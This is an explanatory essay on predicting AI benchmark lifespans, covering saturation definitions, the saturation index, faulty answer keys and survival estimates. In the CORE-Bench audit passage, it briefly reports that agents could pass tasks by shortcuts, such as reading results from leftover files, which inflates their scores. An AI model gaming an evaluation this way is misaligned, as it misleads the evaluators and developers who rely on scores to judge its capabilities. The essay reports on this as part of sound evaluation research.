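# Predicting how long an AI benchmark will last from the properties of its test set

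## What a benchmark is and why its useful life matters

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. Companies quote benchmark scores when they release a model, researchers use them to track progress over the years, and governments have begun to rely on them in regulation. A benchmark becomes saturated when the best models all score so close to the top of the scale that their scores no longer show which is better or by how much. Its lifespan is the time from its release until it saturates. Most benchmarks last only years or even months, according to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025). Some last much longer than others, which raises the question of whether their builders could have predicted the difference.

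A homemade example shows the parts of a benchmark. Staff at Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, bought a piece of IKEA furniture, laid out and labelled the pieces, and gave AI models the instruction manual. They asked the models at which step each piece is first used. Each answer is a step number, so anyone with the answer key can check it quickly. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) puts the top models at around 40% and suggests that a person could do the task in well under half an hour.

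Each question about a piece is an item, and the items together make up the test set. The scoring rule here is the percentage of correct step numbers. A leaderboard is a table that ranks models by score. It matters most for frontier models, the most capable ones at a given date, because the difference between a current model and one five years old is clear without a test.

The scale also has two practical limits. The floor is the score expected from random guessing. If the manual had twenty steps, a model that picked one at random would be right about 5% of the time. The ceiling is the highest score a model can reach in practice. If the staff had written down the wrong step for two pieces out of forty, a model that read the manual perfectly would score 95%.

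### The usual course of scores

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a multiple-choice test of subjects from history to genetics, was useful for about five years. The journalist Timothy B. Lee traces its history in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). Random guessing scores 25%. When MMLU came out in 2020, the older GPT-2 scored 32.4% and GPT-3, the best model at the time, scored 43.9%. GPT-4 reached 86.4% in 2023, GPT-4o 88.7% in 2024 and GPT-4.1 90.2% in 2025. OpenAI's models gained more than 42 points in the first three years and fewer than 4 in the next two.

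About 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain errors, which puts the ceiling near 93%. Frontier models since 2024 have all scored between 88% and 93%, a range so narrow that the differences could be noise. Companies have stopped reporting their MMLU scores.

Plotted over time, such scores trace an S: a flat stretch near the floor, a steep rise, and another flat stretch near the ceiling. Ho and colleagues use this shape to put many benchmarks on one scale. Their formula for the score of a model on a benchmark is

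score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, both in the same units. When the two are equal, the model scores 50%. The slope α sets how steeply scores rise around that point. The formula is a reasonable first description, but it assumes that one number can sum up a model's capability, which the paper acknowledges is false. It also runs from 0% to 100%, so it does not account for guessing or faulty answer keys.

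It also implies that a benchmark is informative mainly in the middle of its range. At a score s, a small gain in capability raises the score by α·s(1 − s) times that gain. This factor is 0.25α at 50% and about 0.05α at 95%, so the same improvement in a model moves the score about five times as far at 50% as at 95%. Random error is also smaller at 95%, but only by a little over half, which does not make up for the smaller change in score.

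When a benchmark is much too hard or much too easy for two models, the difference between their scores disappears. Ho and colleagues point out that the original GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 is much stronger. OpenAI's o1 and o3 would probably both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, a much older test of everyday language understanding.

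Models master a benchmark's easy items first, as *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) describes, and the share of items that can separate one model from another shrinks as the benchmark ages. If the top models all solve the same 900 items out of 1,000, their scores can differ only on the other 100, which are likely to include most of the items with wrong answer keys. On MMLU, GPT-4.1 missed just under 10% of the questions, and faulty questions could account for as much as two thirds of those misses.

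### Who needs to know how long a benchmark will last

People who build benchmarks have the most direct interest in how long they last, because hard items are expensive. *The Benchmark Ceiling* notes that many people can write and check easy or medium items, while hard ones require experts who can work near the limit of human ability in a field and also judge what models will still find difficult. METR, a Berkeley organisation that measures what AI models can do, pays programmers at least $50 an hour to attempt software tasks so that it can rate each task by how long it takes a human. Lee estimates that one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, assuming METR could find someone willing to take several weeks off work. Whether the task is worth that much depends a good deal on whether it will distinguish between models for three months or three years.

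AI developers also use benchmarks to argue that a model lacks some dangerous capability, which requires tests that the model fails. Anthropic's policy calls for further safeguards once a model could fully automate the job of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Anthropic had set score thresholds in advance, below which it could simply rule this out, but Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, roughly reached them. The company instead relied mainly on qualitative impressions and a survey of 16 employees. In computer security, where the policy sets no formal threshold, the model scored close to 100% on a benchmark called Cybench when given thirty attempts at each task. Anthropic wrote that it could no longer use its current benchmarks in that field to track progress.

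The survey was a weak substitute. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) points out that the most reassuring answer available for the key question was "unlikely", defined as any chance below 50%. Five of the 16 employees at first chose a more worrying answer. Anthropic then contacted them to clarify what they had meant, and one never answered the question directly. METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low for this model, but it based that judgement largely on outside evidence, including its own tests and the lack of any credible report, over several months of public use, that the model had automated a field of research.

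METR's own tests were close to their limit by then. They estimate a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that it completes about half the time. For Opus 4.6 the estimate was 12 hours, with a confidence interval that Lee gives as 5 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, and the longest of those take people only about 30 hours. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task might move the estimate to 8 hours or to 20. That November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in a METR update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities relevant to AI research and development are also "getting harder to measure".

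Many evaluators now worry that the world is running out of fixed tests that can put an upper bound on what frontier models can do, and these episodes support that worry. Harder tasks could restore the bound for a while. Lee thinks tasks of 40, 80 and 160 hours would give METR's set at least a couple more years. But each round of harder tasks costs more than the last, and a developer that plans its safety case around a test would like to know how many model releases the test will stay useful for.

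Regulators also depend on benchmarks, and they move more slowly. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, a study of 60 benchmarks, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) mention policy and regulation among the main uses of benchmark scores. In their slides on the study, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) cite Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act, which sets out when a general-purpose model counts as posing a systemic risk, and add that regulatory processes need stable measurement tools.

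A short-lived benchmark gives researchers who track progress over time only a short series of data. One remedy is to link many benchmarks. Ho and colleagues combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and Epoch AI applies the same approach to data it keeps up to date in its *Epoch Capabilities Index*. This works only while new benchmarks arrive before the old ones stop being useful, because linking the results requires models with scores on several of the same benchmarks.

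Benchmarks can be replaced quickly. Humanity's Last Exam, a broad set of very hard questions, appeared in early 2025 with a top score of 13.4%. In April 2026 the top score was 44.7%, and Lee thought that models might begin to saturate the exam in a year or two. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, already lists the original exam under "legacy evaluations" on its methodology page, *Intelligence Benchmarking*, and includes a variant called HLE-Diamond in its current index.

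### Whether rapid saturation is a problem

Benchmark builders disagree about how much this matters. In May 2026, Epoch AI published a podcast in which three of its staff discussed whether benchmarks are "doomed". Anson Ho, the host, presented the pessimists' case that most benchmarks saturate within months and very good ones last a year or two. Builders now spend millions of dollars on benchmarks with such short lives. Time may be a tighter limit than money, since a team could work on a benchmark for six months and find on the last day that models already solve it.

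Tom Adamczewski, an engineer who develops benchmarks, took a middle position. He accepted that costs are rising but expected the benefits to rise too, because knowing what AI can do matters more as AI grows more powerful. If every other benchmark had saturated, he said, the one team with a working test would have something very valuable. He thought the delay could be reduced by having more engineers work in parallel and by using AI tools, which he guessed speed up the work by a factor of two, though he warned that people estimate this badly. His own project gives the pessimists some support. He intended MirrorCode, a set of programming tasks, to be very hard, but models had mastered many of its early tasks before he released it.

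Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch's benchmarking team, was the most optimistic of the three. He attributed the recent run of saturated benchmarks to one jump in ability, when coding agents began to work well. Similar jumps had come with GPT-4 and the first reasoning models, and each time benchmark builders found harder tasks. Some benchmarks outlast a jump, and he cited GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that lasted about two years. He also said that "a saturated benchmark is not a problem." In his view, even a benchmark on which models score 100% on the day of release would be worth having, because it would give people a number where they had only a vague impression of how good the models had become. He thought there would be material for a new benchmark as long as someone could spend half a day trying to get a model to do a useful task and fail.

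Much of the disagreement arises because people want different things from the score. Burnham is right that a top score remains informative, because it shows that models can do tasks like these. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* similarly treats saturation as neutral in itself, and as harmful only when scores converge because the test is too coarse to show differences that still exist. But a top score didn't help Anthropic in February 2026, when the company needed a test that its model would fail, and it is of little help to someone choosing between two frontier models.

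Burnham is optimistic, but builders still have to estimate how long a benchmark will last. He advises teams to release a small sample of tasks early and drop the project if models solve them, which is a rough way to forecast lifespan. Epoch AI's newsletter of the same month describes the old design for reasoning tests as obsolete. Those tests used text-only tasks that are easy to grade and that human experts can do within several hours. According to the newsletter, builders can still make lasting tests by giving up one of these features or by setting problems beyond any human expert, but such tests take more time and money. A wrong guess about lifespan therefore wastes more time and money than it used to.

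### What might predict a lifespan

To forecast a benchmark's lifespan, a builder has to estimate how far the test lies beyond current models and how fast models are closing that gap. The speed has little to do with the test set, and estimates of it differ. In April 2026 Lee worked with a time horizon that doubles every six or seven months, while Ho and colleagues had estimated about five. If a builder makes tasks eight times as long as the ones models can do now, the time horizon has to double three times to reach them, which would take 18 to 21 months at Lee's rate and about 15 at the faster one. The latest jump Lee describes was even faster, with an estimated time horizon for Opus 4.6 twice that of GPT-5.2, a model only two months older, though he could not tell whether the acceleration was real or a statistical artefact.

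A builder can control some of what determines how long a benchmark lasts. Which properties, publicly visible at release, predict its useful life, and how well?

Several properties of a test set might predict how long a benchmark stays useful. One is the answer format, which is closed-ended if a model chooses among given options and open-ended if it produces text, code or actions. Another is how quickly and reliably a program or a person can check an answer. It may also matter whether the builders publish the items or keep them private, and whether they keep only the items that current models get wrong. Builders may write the items by hand, hire experts or crowd workers, or generate them from templates or with AI. Test sets also differ in size, language, type of task, difficulty at release and the spread of that difficulty. Akhtar and colleagues tested several of these properties as formal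 hypotheses, along with age and popularity, which nobody can observe on release day.

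## What counts as saturated, and how lifespan is measured

To find out whether any of these properties predicts how long a benchmark lasts, researchers need to know when each benchmark stopped distinguishing the best models. They have to infer that date from published scores, and it depends on how they define saturation. Under one common rule, a benchmark is saturated once a model matches human performance. Other rules require the best score to pass a fixed threshold, such as 90%, or the leading models to score so closely that chance could explain the differences.

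### Three definitions applied to CORE-Bench

CORE-Bench asks an AI agent (a model plus a scaffold, the software that lets the model run commands and use tools) to reproduce the results of a published scientific paper from its code and data. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) corrected the hardest version of the benchmark, which left 39 tasks, and ran 20 agents on it. Five successive OpenAI models, run with the same scaffold and reasoning setting, scored 84.6% (GPT-5), 87.2% (GPT-5.1), 94.9% (GPT-5.2), 97.4% (GPT-5.3-Codex) and 94.9% (GPT-5.4). The corrected tasks are newer than most of these models, so the dates below show when the first model able to meet each rule was released.

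Whether a benchmark is saturated under the human-level rule depends on which humans set the baseline. Nadgir and colleagues also asked people to reproduce 20 other papers, and about a fifth of the attempts without AI help reached the three-hour limit. That suggests a human score of roughly 80%, which GPT-5 passed in August 2025. But the benchmark's builders chose only papers whose code was known to run, so a patient expert with no time limit should in principle score 100%. Only one agent did, using Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026. Akhtar and colleagues leave human baselines out of their definition of saturation because the baselines are often missing or inconsistently measured, and because models that have all passed the human score may still differ from one another.

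A fixed score threshold is easier to apply, but whether a benchmark counts as saturated can depend on the threshold chosen. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 solved 37 of 39 tasks, each worth 2.6 points, which put it above 90% but about a tenth of a point short of 95%. Epoch AI uses a similar rule for the subject-specific versions of its capabilities index, which require a model to have at least two benchmark scores between 5% and 95%.

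The statistical rule needs several models to compare, and the OpenAI series reached five in March 2026 with GPT-5.4. The best model solved 38 tasks and the weakest 33, a gap of 12.8 points. With so few tasks, the standard error of that gap (the typical size of the part due to chance) is about 6.3 points. The gap is therefore 2.03 standard errors wide, slightly above the usual cut-off of 1.96, so the five models are only just distinguishable. If every combination of model and scaffold counts as a separate competitor, the top five are closer together. The best agent scored 100% and the next four tied at 97.4%, one task behind.

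| Rule | First met by | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Human level with a three-hour limit (about 80%) | GPT-5 | August 2025 |
| Best score above 90% | GPT-5.2 | December 2025 |
| Best score above 95% | GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 |
| Human level with no time limit (100%) | Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 |
| Top five agents statistically alike | Agents using GPT-5.4 and others | March 2026 |
| Five OpenAI models statistically alike | Narrowly missed | – |

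CORE-Bench came out in September 2024, so its lifespan is 11 months by the loosest rule and 18 months by one of the stricter ones. Comparing lifespans across benchmarks requires using the same rule for all of them, because otherwise differences between rules will look like differences between tests.

### Saturation, stagnation and abandonment

Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated only when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest the benchmark allows. If the scores are indistinguishable but well below that ceiling, the benchmark has stagnated. Their example is LiveBench, whose top five models scored within about one point of each other at around 79%. A stagnated benchmark can become useful again when a new kind of model arrives, as happened with some mathematics tests when developers began training models to reason at length. A study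 that counts stagnation as saturation will therefore underestimate some benchmarks' lifespans.

People also abandon benchmarks for reasons that may have little to do with the scores. Artificial Analysis moved the original Humanity's Last Exam to its legacy list while the best models were still getting around half of the questions wrong. Nadgir and colleagues, by contrast, kept using CORE-Bench after accuracy had saturated. They ran five agents five more times each and asked how confident each agent was in its answers. The agents passed 93% of the time but reported an average confidence of 32.1%, and their confidence was no better than guessing at separating right answers from wrong ones. The researchers object to replacing a benchmark as soon as accuracy levels off, which they call "retire-and-replace". Their argument is a good one for developers choosing an agent, but it does not help people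 who need the accuracy score to rank models. Lifespan here means how long a benchmark can be used for that ranking.

### The saturation index

Akhtar and colleagues turn the statistical rule into a number between 0 and 1. They take the five best scores on a benchmark, written as fractions from s₁ (the best) to s₅, and estimate the standard error of each score as

SE(s) = √(s(1 − s) / n_eff), where n_eff = n^0.5

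and n is the number of items. They then divide the gap between the first and fifth scores by the standard error of that gap:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / √(SE(s₁)² + SE(s₅)²)

saturation index = exp(−R²).

If the five scores are identical, R is 0 and the index is 1. As the gap grows relative to the error, the index falls towards 0. The paper's labels for the index are very low below 0.01, low up to 0.3, moderate up to 0.7, high up to 0.9, and very high from 0.9.

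The formula uses an effective number of items, n_eff, which is the square root of the actual number, n. A textbook calculation would use n itself. But the benchmarks in the study range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and with n in the formula, the largest would have almost no error and would hardly ever look saturated. The square root reduces this effect, but it also means that a 500-item test is treated as if it had about 22 items.

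MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, shows how much that choice matters. The best model in the study answered 496 problems correctly (99.2%), and the fifth-best answered 491 (98.2%).

- The two variance terms are 0.992 × 0.008 = 0.0079 and 0.982 × 0.018 = 0.0177, which add up to 0.0256.
- Dividing by √500 = 22.4 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.034.
- R is 0.010 / 0.034 = 0.30, and the index is exp(−0.087) = 0.92, or "very high".

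With the same scores but all 500 items in the formula, the standard error drops to 0.0072, R rises to 1.40 and the index falls to 0.14, which is "low".

An ordinary significance test would not separate the two models in either calculation, because both values of R are below 1.96. Akhtar and colleagues use the same cut-off to define when models are statistically alike. But an R of 1.96 corresponds to an index of only 0.02, while their "high" band begins at 0.7, where R is 0.6. Most of their "low" band therefore covers benchmarks whose top models are alike by this test. Humanity's Last Exam is one of these benchmarks, with an R of 1.23 and an index of 0.22, although they describe it as keeping strong discriminative power.

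That description is right, because the exam has 2,500 questions and its top five models were 11.4 points apart, nearly nine standard errors by the textbook formula. The mismatch comes from an inflated standard error combined with strict bands. The bands would be too strict even with textbook standard errors. If five equally able models had independent luck, the gap between best and worst would average about 1.6 standard errors, which corresponds to an index of 0.07. (Real models answer the same items, so they share some of that luck and the gap is usually smaller.) The index is best used to compare how compressed different benchmarks look.

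The paper's sensitivity checks support that reading. The rank correlations below compare the order of the 60 benchmarks under the standard settings with their order under an alternative. A correlation of 1 would mean the two orders are identical.

| Change to the standard settings | Rank correlation | Benchmarks that keep their band |
|---|---|---|
| Top three models instead of five | 0.92 | 48.3% |
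| Ignore the number of items (n_eff = 1) | 0.88 | 23.3% |
| Use the full number of items (n_eff = n) | 0.92 | 18.3% |

Akhtar and colleagues point out that most benchmarks that change band move to a neighbouring one, although MATH-500 moves three bands. The ranking is stable enough to test whether older or smaller benchmarks tend to be more saturated, which is how they mainly use it. Measuring a lifespan is harder because it requires the date on which a benchmark crossed a particular threshold, and a change of settings can shift that date considerably.

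The index also has no term for the ceiling. It uses the best observed score as a stand-in, so the top model is at the ceiling by construction and the second half of the definition is always met. Suppose the best model solves 3 of 300 problems on a new benchmark and the fifth-best solves none. R is 0.42 and the index is 0.84, which counts as "high" saturation even though the best model fails 99% of the problems. For the same gap between models, the index is also slightly higher when scores are mid-range than when they are near 100%, because chance errors are largest in the middle of the scale. A one-point gap on a 500-item test gives 0.92 when scores are around 99% and more than 0.99 when they are around 50%. Using the index to date saturation therefore requires a separate check of how close the scores are to the real ceiling.

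### Wrong answer keys and the real ceiling

Wrong answer keys limit the score a model can get by answering correctly. A model can exceed that limit only by making the same mistakes as the people who wrote the keys, or by having seen them in training. Under a fixed 90% threshold, a benchmark with wrong keys for 20% of its items would never saturate, however good the models became.

Several groups have tried to estimate the ceiling of Humanity's Last Exam. FutureHouse, a nonprofit that builds AI tools for science, judged about 29% of the chemistry and biology answers to be wrong or misleading. Part of the reason, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, is that the exam's original reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully check its accuracy. The exam's builders then ran their own check on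 biology, chemistry and health questions. Experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers, according to an update to *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* (2025), and the builders considered this rate normal for questions this difficult.

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Alibaba reviewed all 2,500 questions. They accepted 668 unchanged, repaired 1,143 and could not settle the remaining 689. These counts do not give the ceiling directly, since an uncertain question may still have the right answer, so the change in model scores is more helpful. Eight leading models gained 7 to 10 points on average on the revised exam, and 30 to 40 points on the questions whose wording or answer had been wrong. If the whole gain came from those questions, they would make up about a quarter of the exam, which is between the other two estimates.

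If error rates of 18% to 29% held across every subject, the ceiling would be between 71% and 82%. In mid-2026, the blogger ddxgz reported in *Frontier Model Benchmarks Need Maintenance, Audits, and Rolling Updates* that Claude Opus 4.8 had scored 49.8% without tools and 57.9% with them, and saw some headroom left. On these estimates, the model with tools had 13 to 24 points of headroom, rather than the 42 points between its score and 100%.

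FrontierMath had errors on a similar scale. In May 2026 Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that most of the flags were probably valid. The corrected version came out a month later, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original 350. Expert mathematicians had written and vetted these problems, and the base set had been complete for more than a year. In October Epoch AI began reviewing other people's tests through a programme called Benchmark Reviews, which Stewart (2026) presents in *The Epoch Brief* as a consistent source of information on benchmark quality.

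The CORE-Bench audit suggests that such errors can stay hidden for so long because weaker agents rarely get far enough to run into them. Nadgir and colleagues found 15 errors in the 45 original tasks, including wrong answers, badly formed questions, faulty grading and tasks that nobody could solve. In 20 tasks, they found that an agent could take a shortcut, for example by reading the result from a file left over from an earlier run. Weaker agents had rarely reached these shortcuts either. Errors lower a capable agent's score, while shortcuts inflate it. Fixing both did not restore the benchmark's ability to distinguish agents by accuracy.

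Ten people answered each question in VQA v2, a set of questions about images, so their disagreement can help identify official answers that may be wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) treats an official answer as disputed if no more than three of the ten people gave it. Questions with disputed answers make up 13% of all questions but 53% of those that every tested model fails. For one of them, the official answer is "photoshop", which only one of the ten people gave, while the models answered "camouflage", "genetics" and "zebra". Once the top models fail few questions besides the disputed ones, a higher score may only mean that a model matches more of the faulty official answers.

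An easy way to look for questions with wrong answer keys is to find those where every model agrees on a different answer. In December 2026, Liang Yue and Eric Vance gave 5,406 MMLU questions to 12 models, as reported in EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026). All 12 agreed on an answer other than the official one for 69 questions. The researchers could settle 63 of these, and the official answer was wrong in all 63. The method missed 51 of the 85 errors that an earlier expert review had corrected, so it gives only a minimum error rate.

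It may also work less well elsewhere. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) applies a similar check to MMStar, another image test, and finds that models agree on an answer that differs from the key on 8.9% of the items. That audit used only three models and counts these items as candidates for review, because models tend to make the same mistakes. When two of the models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 64% to 74% of the time, compared with 26% to 27% in a comparison that removed the link between items.

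### Benchmarks that have not saturated yet

Even with a clear rule and a known ceiling, some benchmarks have no end date because they are still in use. Statisticians call such cases censored observations. Humanity's Last Exam, for example, had lasted about 17 months by the middle of 2026, so its lifespan is at least that long. Leaving it out of an average would discard that information, and counting it as 17 months would treat it as already finished.

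The table below gives rough lifespans for eight benchmarks. Here a benchmark counts as saturated once its best scores are above 90% and no longer clearly separate the leading models. A plus sign marks a censored observation, which ends on the last date when the evidence shows the benchmark was still unsaturated.

| Benchmark | Released | Last date | Months | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, first version | February 2025 | May 2026 | 15+ | Faulty problems kept 90% out of reach |
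| Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025 | Mid-2026 | 17+ | 57.9% with tools |
| Cybench | August 2024 | February 2026 | 18 | Close to 100% in thirty attempts |
| CORE-Bench | September 2024 | March 2026 | 18 | Top five agents at 97.4% to 100% |
| GPQA | November 2023 | About November 2025 | 24 | Burnham's estimate of two years |
| TruthfulQA | September 2021 | November 2025 | 50+ | Saturation index of 0.55 |
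| MATH-500 | March 2021 | July 2025 | 52 | Top five models at 98.2% to 99.2% |
| MMLU | September 2020 | January 2025 | 52 | Leading models above 90% |

Some of these dates involve a choice. FrontierMath's lifespan starts with the completion of its 300-problem base set, which systems-analysis.ru dates to 28 February 2025. MMLU's end date comes from the paper *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), which described models as already scoring over 90% on MMLU. Lee's looser count gave MMLU about five years. Akhtar and colleagues date MATH-500 from the larger MATH collection of March 2021, but OpenAI researchers selected the 500 problems in 2023, and counting from then would roughly halve the lifespan.

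The Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use to estimate how long patients survive, includes both benchmarks that have saturated and those that have not. Each time a benchmark saturates, the method calculates the share of benchmarks under observation that remain unsaturated, then multiplies these shares together.

1. FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam leave observation at 15 and 17 months, before anything has saturated. Six benchmarks remain.
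2. At 18 months Cybench and CORE-Bench saturate. Four of the six survive, so the estimated share lasting longer than 18 months is 67%.
3. At 24 months GPQA saturates and three of the remaining four survive. The estimate becomes 0.67 × 0.75 = 50%.
4. TruthfulQA leaves observation at 50 months. MATH-500 and MMLU both saturate at 52, and the estimate drops to zero.

On this estimate, half of the benchmarks last longer than two years, and the mean lifespan is 36 months. Among the five saturated benchmarks alone, two (40%) lasted longer than two years, and the mean was 33 months. Counting only saturated benchmarks lowers both figures, as expected, because benchmarks that last a long time are less likely to have saturated yet.

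All of the correction here comes from TruthfulQA. Leaving out FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam gives the same estimate, because neither had yet outlived any benchmark that saturated. With only eight cases, one more long-lived benchmark could change the result a good deal.

The bias is harder to correct for recent benchmarks, which matter most to builders. Five of the eight came out in November 2023 or later, and the three of these that have saturated lasted 20 months on average. If Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath both last three years, the average for the five will be 26 months, but no statistical method can determine in advance whether they will. The older benchmarks are a poor guide because models were far weaker during much of those benchmarks' lives and may have been improving at a different speed.

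Kaplan–Meier also assumes that benchmarks which leave observation have the same prospects as those that stay, which can be false when evaluators abandon benchmarks. If evaluators tend to drop a benchmark when they expect models to master it soon, the dropped benchmarks were closer to saturation than the rest, and the estimated lifespans will be too long. If they drop benchmarks because the answer keys are unreliable, as they might with one whose ceiling is 75%, the estimates could be too short, since scores on those benchmarks might never have reached 90%.

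## What studies of many benchmarks have found

Eight benchmarks are too few to show which properties make a test last. Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, assembled the first large collection, 3,765 computer vision and language benchmarks from Papers With Code, a website that gathered published results. Only 1,935 (51%) had results from three or more dates. Researchers had largely ignored the others, so nobody can measure how long those tests would have stayed useful, and every later study has the same gap.

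### Three shapes of progress

Ott and colleagues studied curves showing how the record score on each benchmark rose over time. They kept only curves with at least five record-setting results over at least a year, which left 1,079 curves from 654 benchmarks. A benchmark scored in several ways has several curves. A clustering algorithm then sorted the curves by shape into three groups. The examples of each pattern below come from the paper.

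| Shape of the curve | Curves | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | 460 | 43% | ImageNet (recognising objects in photographs) |
| Early flattening | 378 | 35% | UCF101 (recognising human actions in video) |
| Stagnation, then a burst | 241 | 22% | PROTEINS (classifying proteins) |

The 378 curves that flattened early include stagnated and abandoned benchmarks as well as saturated ones, because the curve looks the same in each case.

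The curves that ended in a burst show how hard it is to interpret a flat stretch while it is happening. Ott and colleagues measure each improvement as a share of the whole gain so far:

rᵢ = (Rᵢ − Rᵢ₋₁) / (M − A)

Here Rᵢ is the i-th record, A is the first and M is the latest. Suppose the record on a benchmark goes from 60% to 65%, 66% and 66.5%. The first step makes up 77% of the total gain, so the curve looks like early flattening. If a new kind of model then scores 90%, the first step shrinks to 17% of the total gain and the last step makes up 78%. The benchmark is now classified as a burst, although its test set hasn't changed.

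Of the 619 curves classed as flattened or as bursts, 39% are bursts. Some of the other 378 may have jumped since the study. A builder who sees the record stall for a year therefore has little basis for concluding that the test is finished or that it will last another year.

Steady growth in scores can also end abruptly. *AI Benchmarks Hit Saturation* (2023), from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, reports that the best accuracy on ImageNet was 91% in 2021 and rose by only 0.1 percentage points in 2022. The institute's AI Index team examined about 50 benchmarks and found so little progress on most of them that it left some out of its annual report.

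The cause of a burst of progress often lies outside the benchmark. Ott and colleagues point out that methods spread between fields. Researchers applied convolutional networks, which had driven progress in computer vision, to text classification, and later applied transformers, developed for language processing, to images. Gains on language benchmarks were modest until 2018, when a cluster of large gains began. The builders of an image benchmark could not have predicted from its images when a method designed for text would improve the scores.

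Some of the bursts may be artefacts of missing data, because if the website missed several small improvements in a row, the next one it listed would look like a jump. Ott and colleagues estimated that the website held about a third of all record scores, based on a random sample of 365 papers that cited any of 20 datasets. Only 14 of those papers reported record scores, so any share from a fifth to a half would fit the sample reasonably well.

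The study compared 20 heavily used datasets with 20 little-used ones. The popular datasets served more types of task and had more sub-benchmarks, and 35% of them had their own leaderboard, compared with none of the little-used ones. Ott and colleagues recommend building benchmarks from several parts, partly to extend their lifespan. That is plausible, but the study did not test whether any design property delays saturation. Its comparison measured how many papers used a dataset, and a popular dataset can saturate quickly.

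### Sixty benchmarks at one date

Akhtar and colleagues studied why some benchmarks saturate sooner than others. They started with 190 benchmarks mentioned in 61 reports that major AI developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept those that appeared in at least five reports, were text-only, and had public documentation, a clear scoring procedure and a good leaderboard. They added two more from a search of highly cited papers, then included tests of kinds that were still scarce in the set, such as multilingual ones, for a total of 60.

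Twenty-three researchers recorded the benchmarks' properties, 14 in all, and a second person reviewed each set of entries. The main text of the paper lists five hypotheses, and an appendix adds the last of these six:

- Benchmarks with public test sets saturate faster than those with private ones.
- English-only benchmarks saturate faster than multilingual ones.
- Benchmarks written by people last longer than those written wholly or partly by AI.
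- Closed-ended benchmarks saturate faster than open-ended ones.
- Older and more widely used benchmarks saturate faster.
- Benchmarks built from templates saturate faster than those with free-form items.

A benchmark's age and its number of test items were the most consistent predictors of how long it lasted. The researchers found no reliable effect of secrecy, answer format or templates. Multilingual and expert-written tests appeared to last longer, but the researchers could not separate this advantage from the effect of the tests' age.

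Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 (48%) had a saturation index of at least 0.7, the level that the paper counts as saturated, and 14 of those reached 0.9. The 48% is best read as the share of well-known text benchmarks on which the top five scores are close together, not the share that models had nearly mastered, because it includes stagnated benchmarks such as LiveBench. The count also depends on the square root in the index formula.

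The sample probably leaves out the shortest lifespans, because a test that models mastered within weeks would rarely appear in five developers' reports. The 60 benchmarks are also not independent. Six are MMLU and its revisions, extensions and translations, and three are versions of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A model that does well on the original benchmark will usually do well on its variants.

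### Age and popularity

Of the benchmarks less than 24 months old, 42.9% are saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than 60 months old. The mean index is 0.51 in the youngest group, 0.52 in the middle one and 0.60 in the oldest. Akhtar and colleagues report that this trend is not statistically significant. If each group had about 20 benchmarks, the 11.6-point difference in saturation rates would amount to two or three benchmarks, with a standard error of about 16 points.

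The saturation rate is 43% in the youngest group and 54.5% in the oldest, a surprisingly small difference. If saturation were permanent and benchmarks of every generation saturated at the same steady rate, the rate in the oldest group would be much higher. Even if every benchmark in the youngest group were a full 24 months old, 43% saturation by that age would imply about 75% by 60 months, and more after that.

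Faster AI progress alone cannot explain this, because developers can also run today's models on the old tests, though often nobody has published the scores. Akhtar and colleagues note that many leaderboards are out of date, so the top five on an old test may be old models with wide gaps between their scores. Developers may also have stopped reporting scores on old tests that no longer separate models, which would leave the more durable tests in the sample. Among young benchmarks, the index raises the share by counting tests like LiveBench, where the top models score close together but well below the maximum.

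A benchmark's questions can be older than its release date. The Indian-language version of MMLU was released in 2024, but it translates a test that had been public since 2020.

Age also confounds the relationship between popularity and saturation. Benchmarks with more citations tend to be more saturated, but older benchmarks have had longer to collect citations. Once the researchers controlled for age, the correlation between citations and the index was 0.22, with a p-value of 0.12. The correlations were weaker for the growth rate of citations (0.13) and the number of developers' reports that used the benchmark (0.05). With 60 cases, a correlation of 0.22 is compatible with a true value from about zero to 0.45, so popularity may still have a moderate effect. Such an effect would be hard to detect in this sample because most of its benchmarks are popular.

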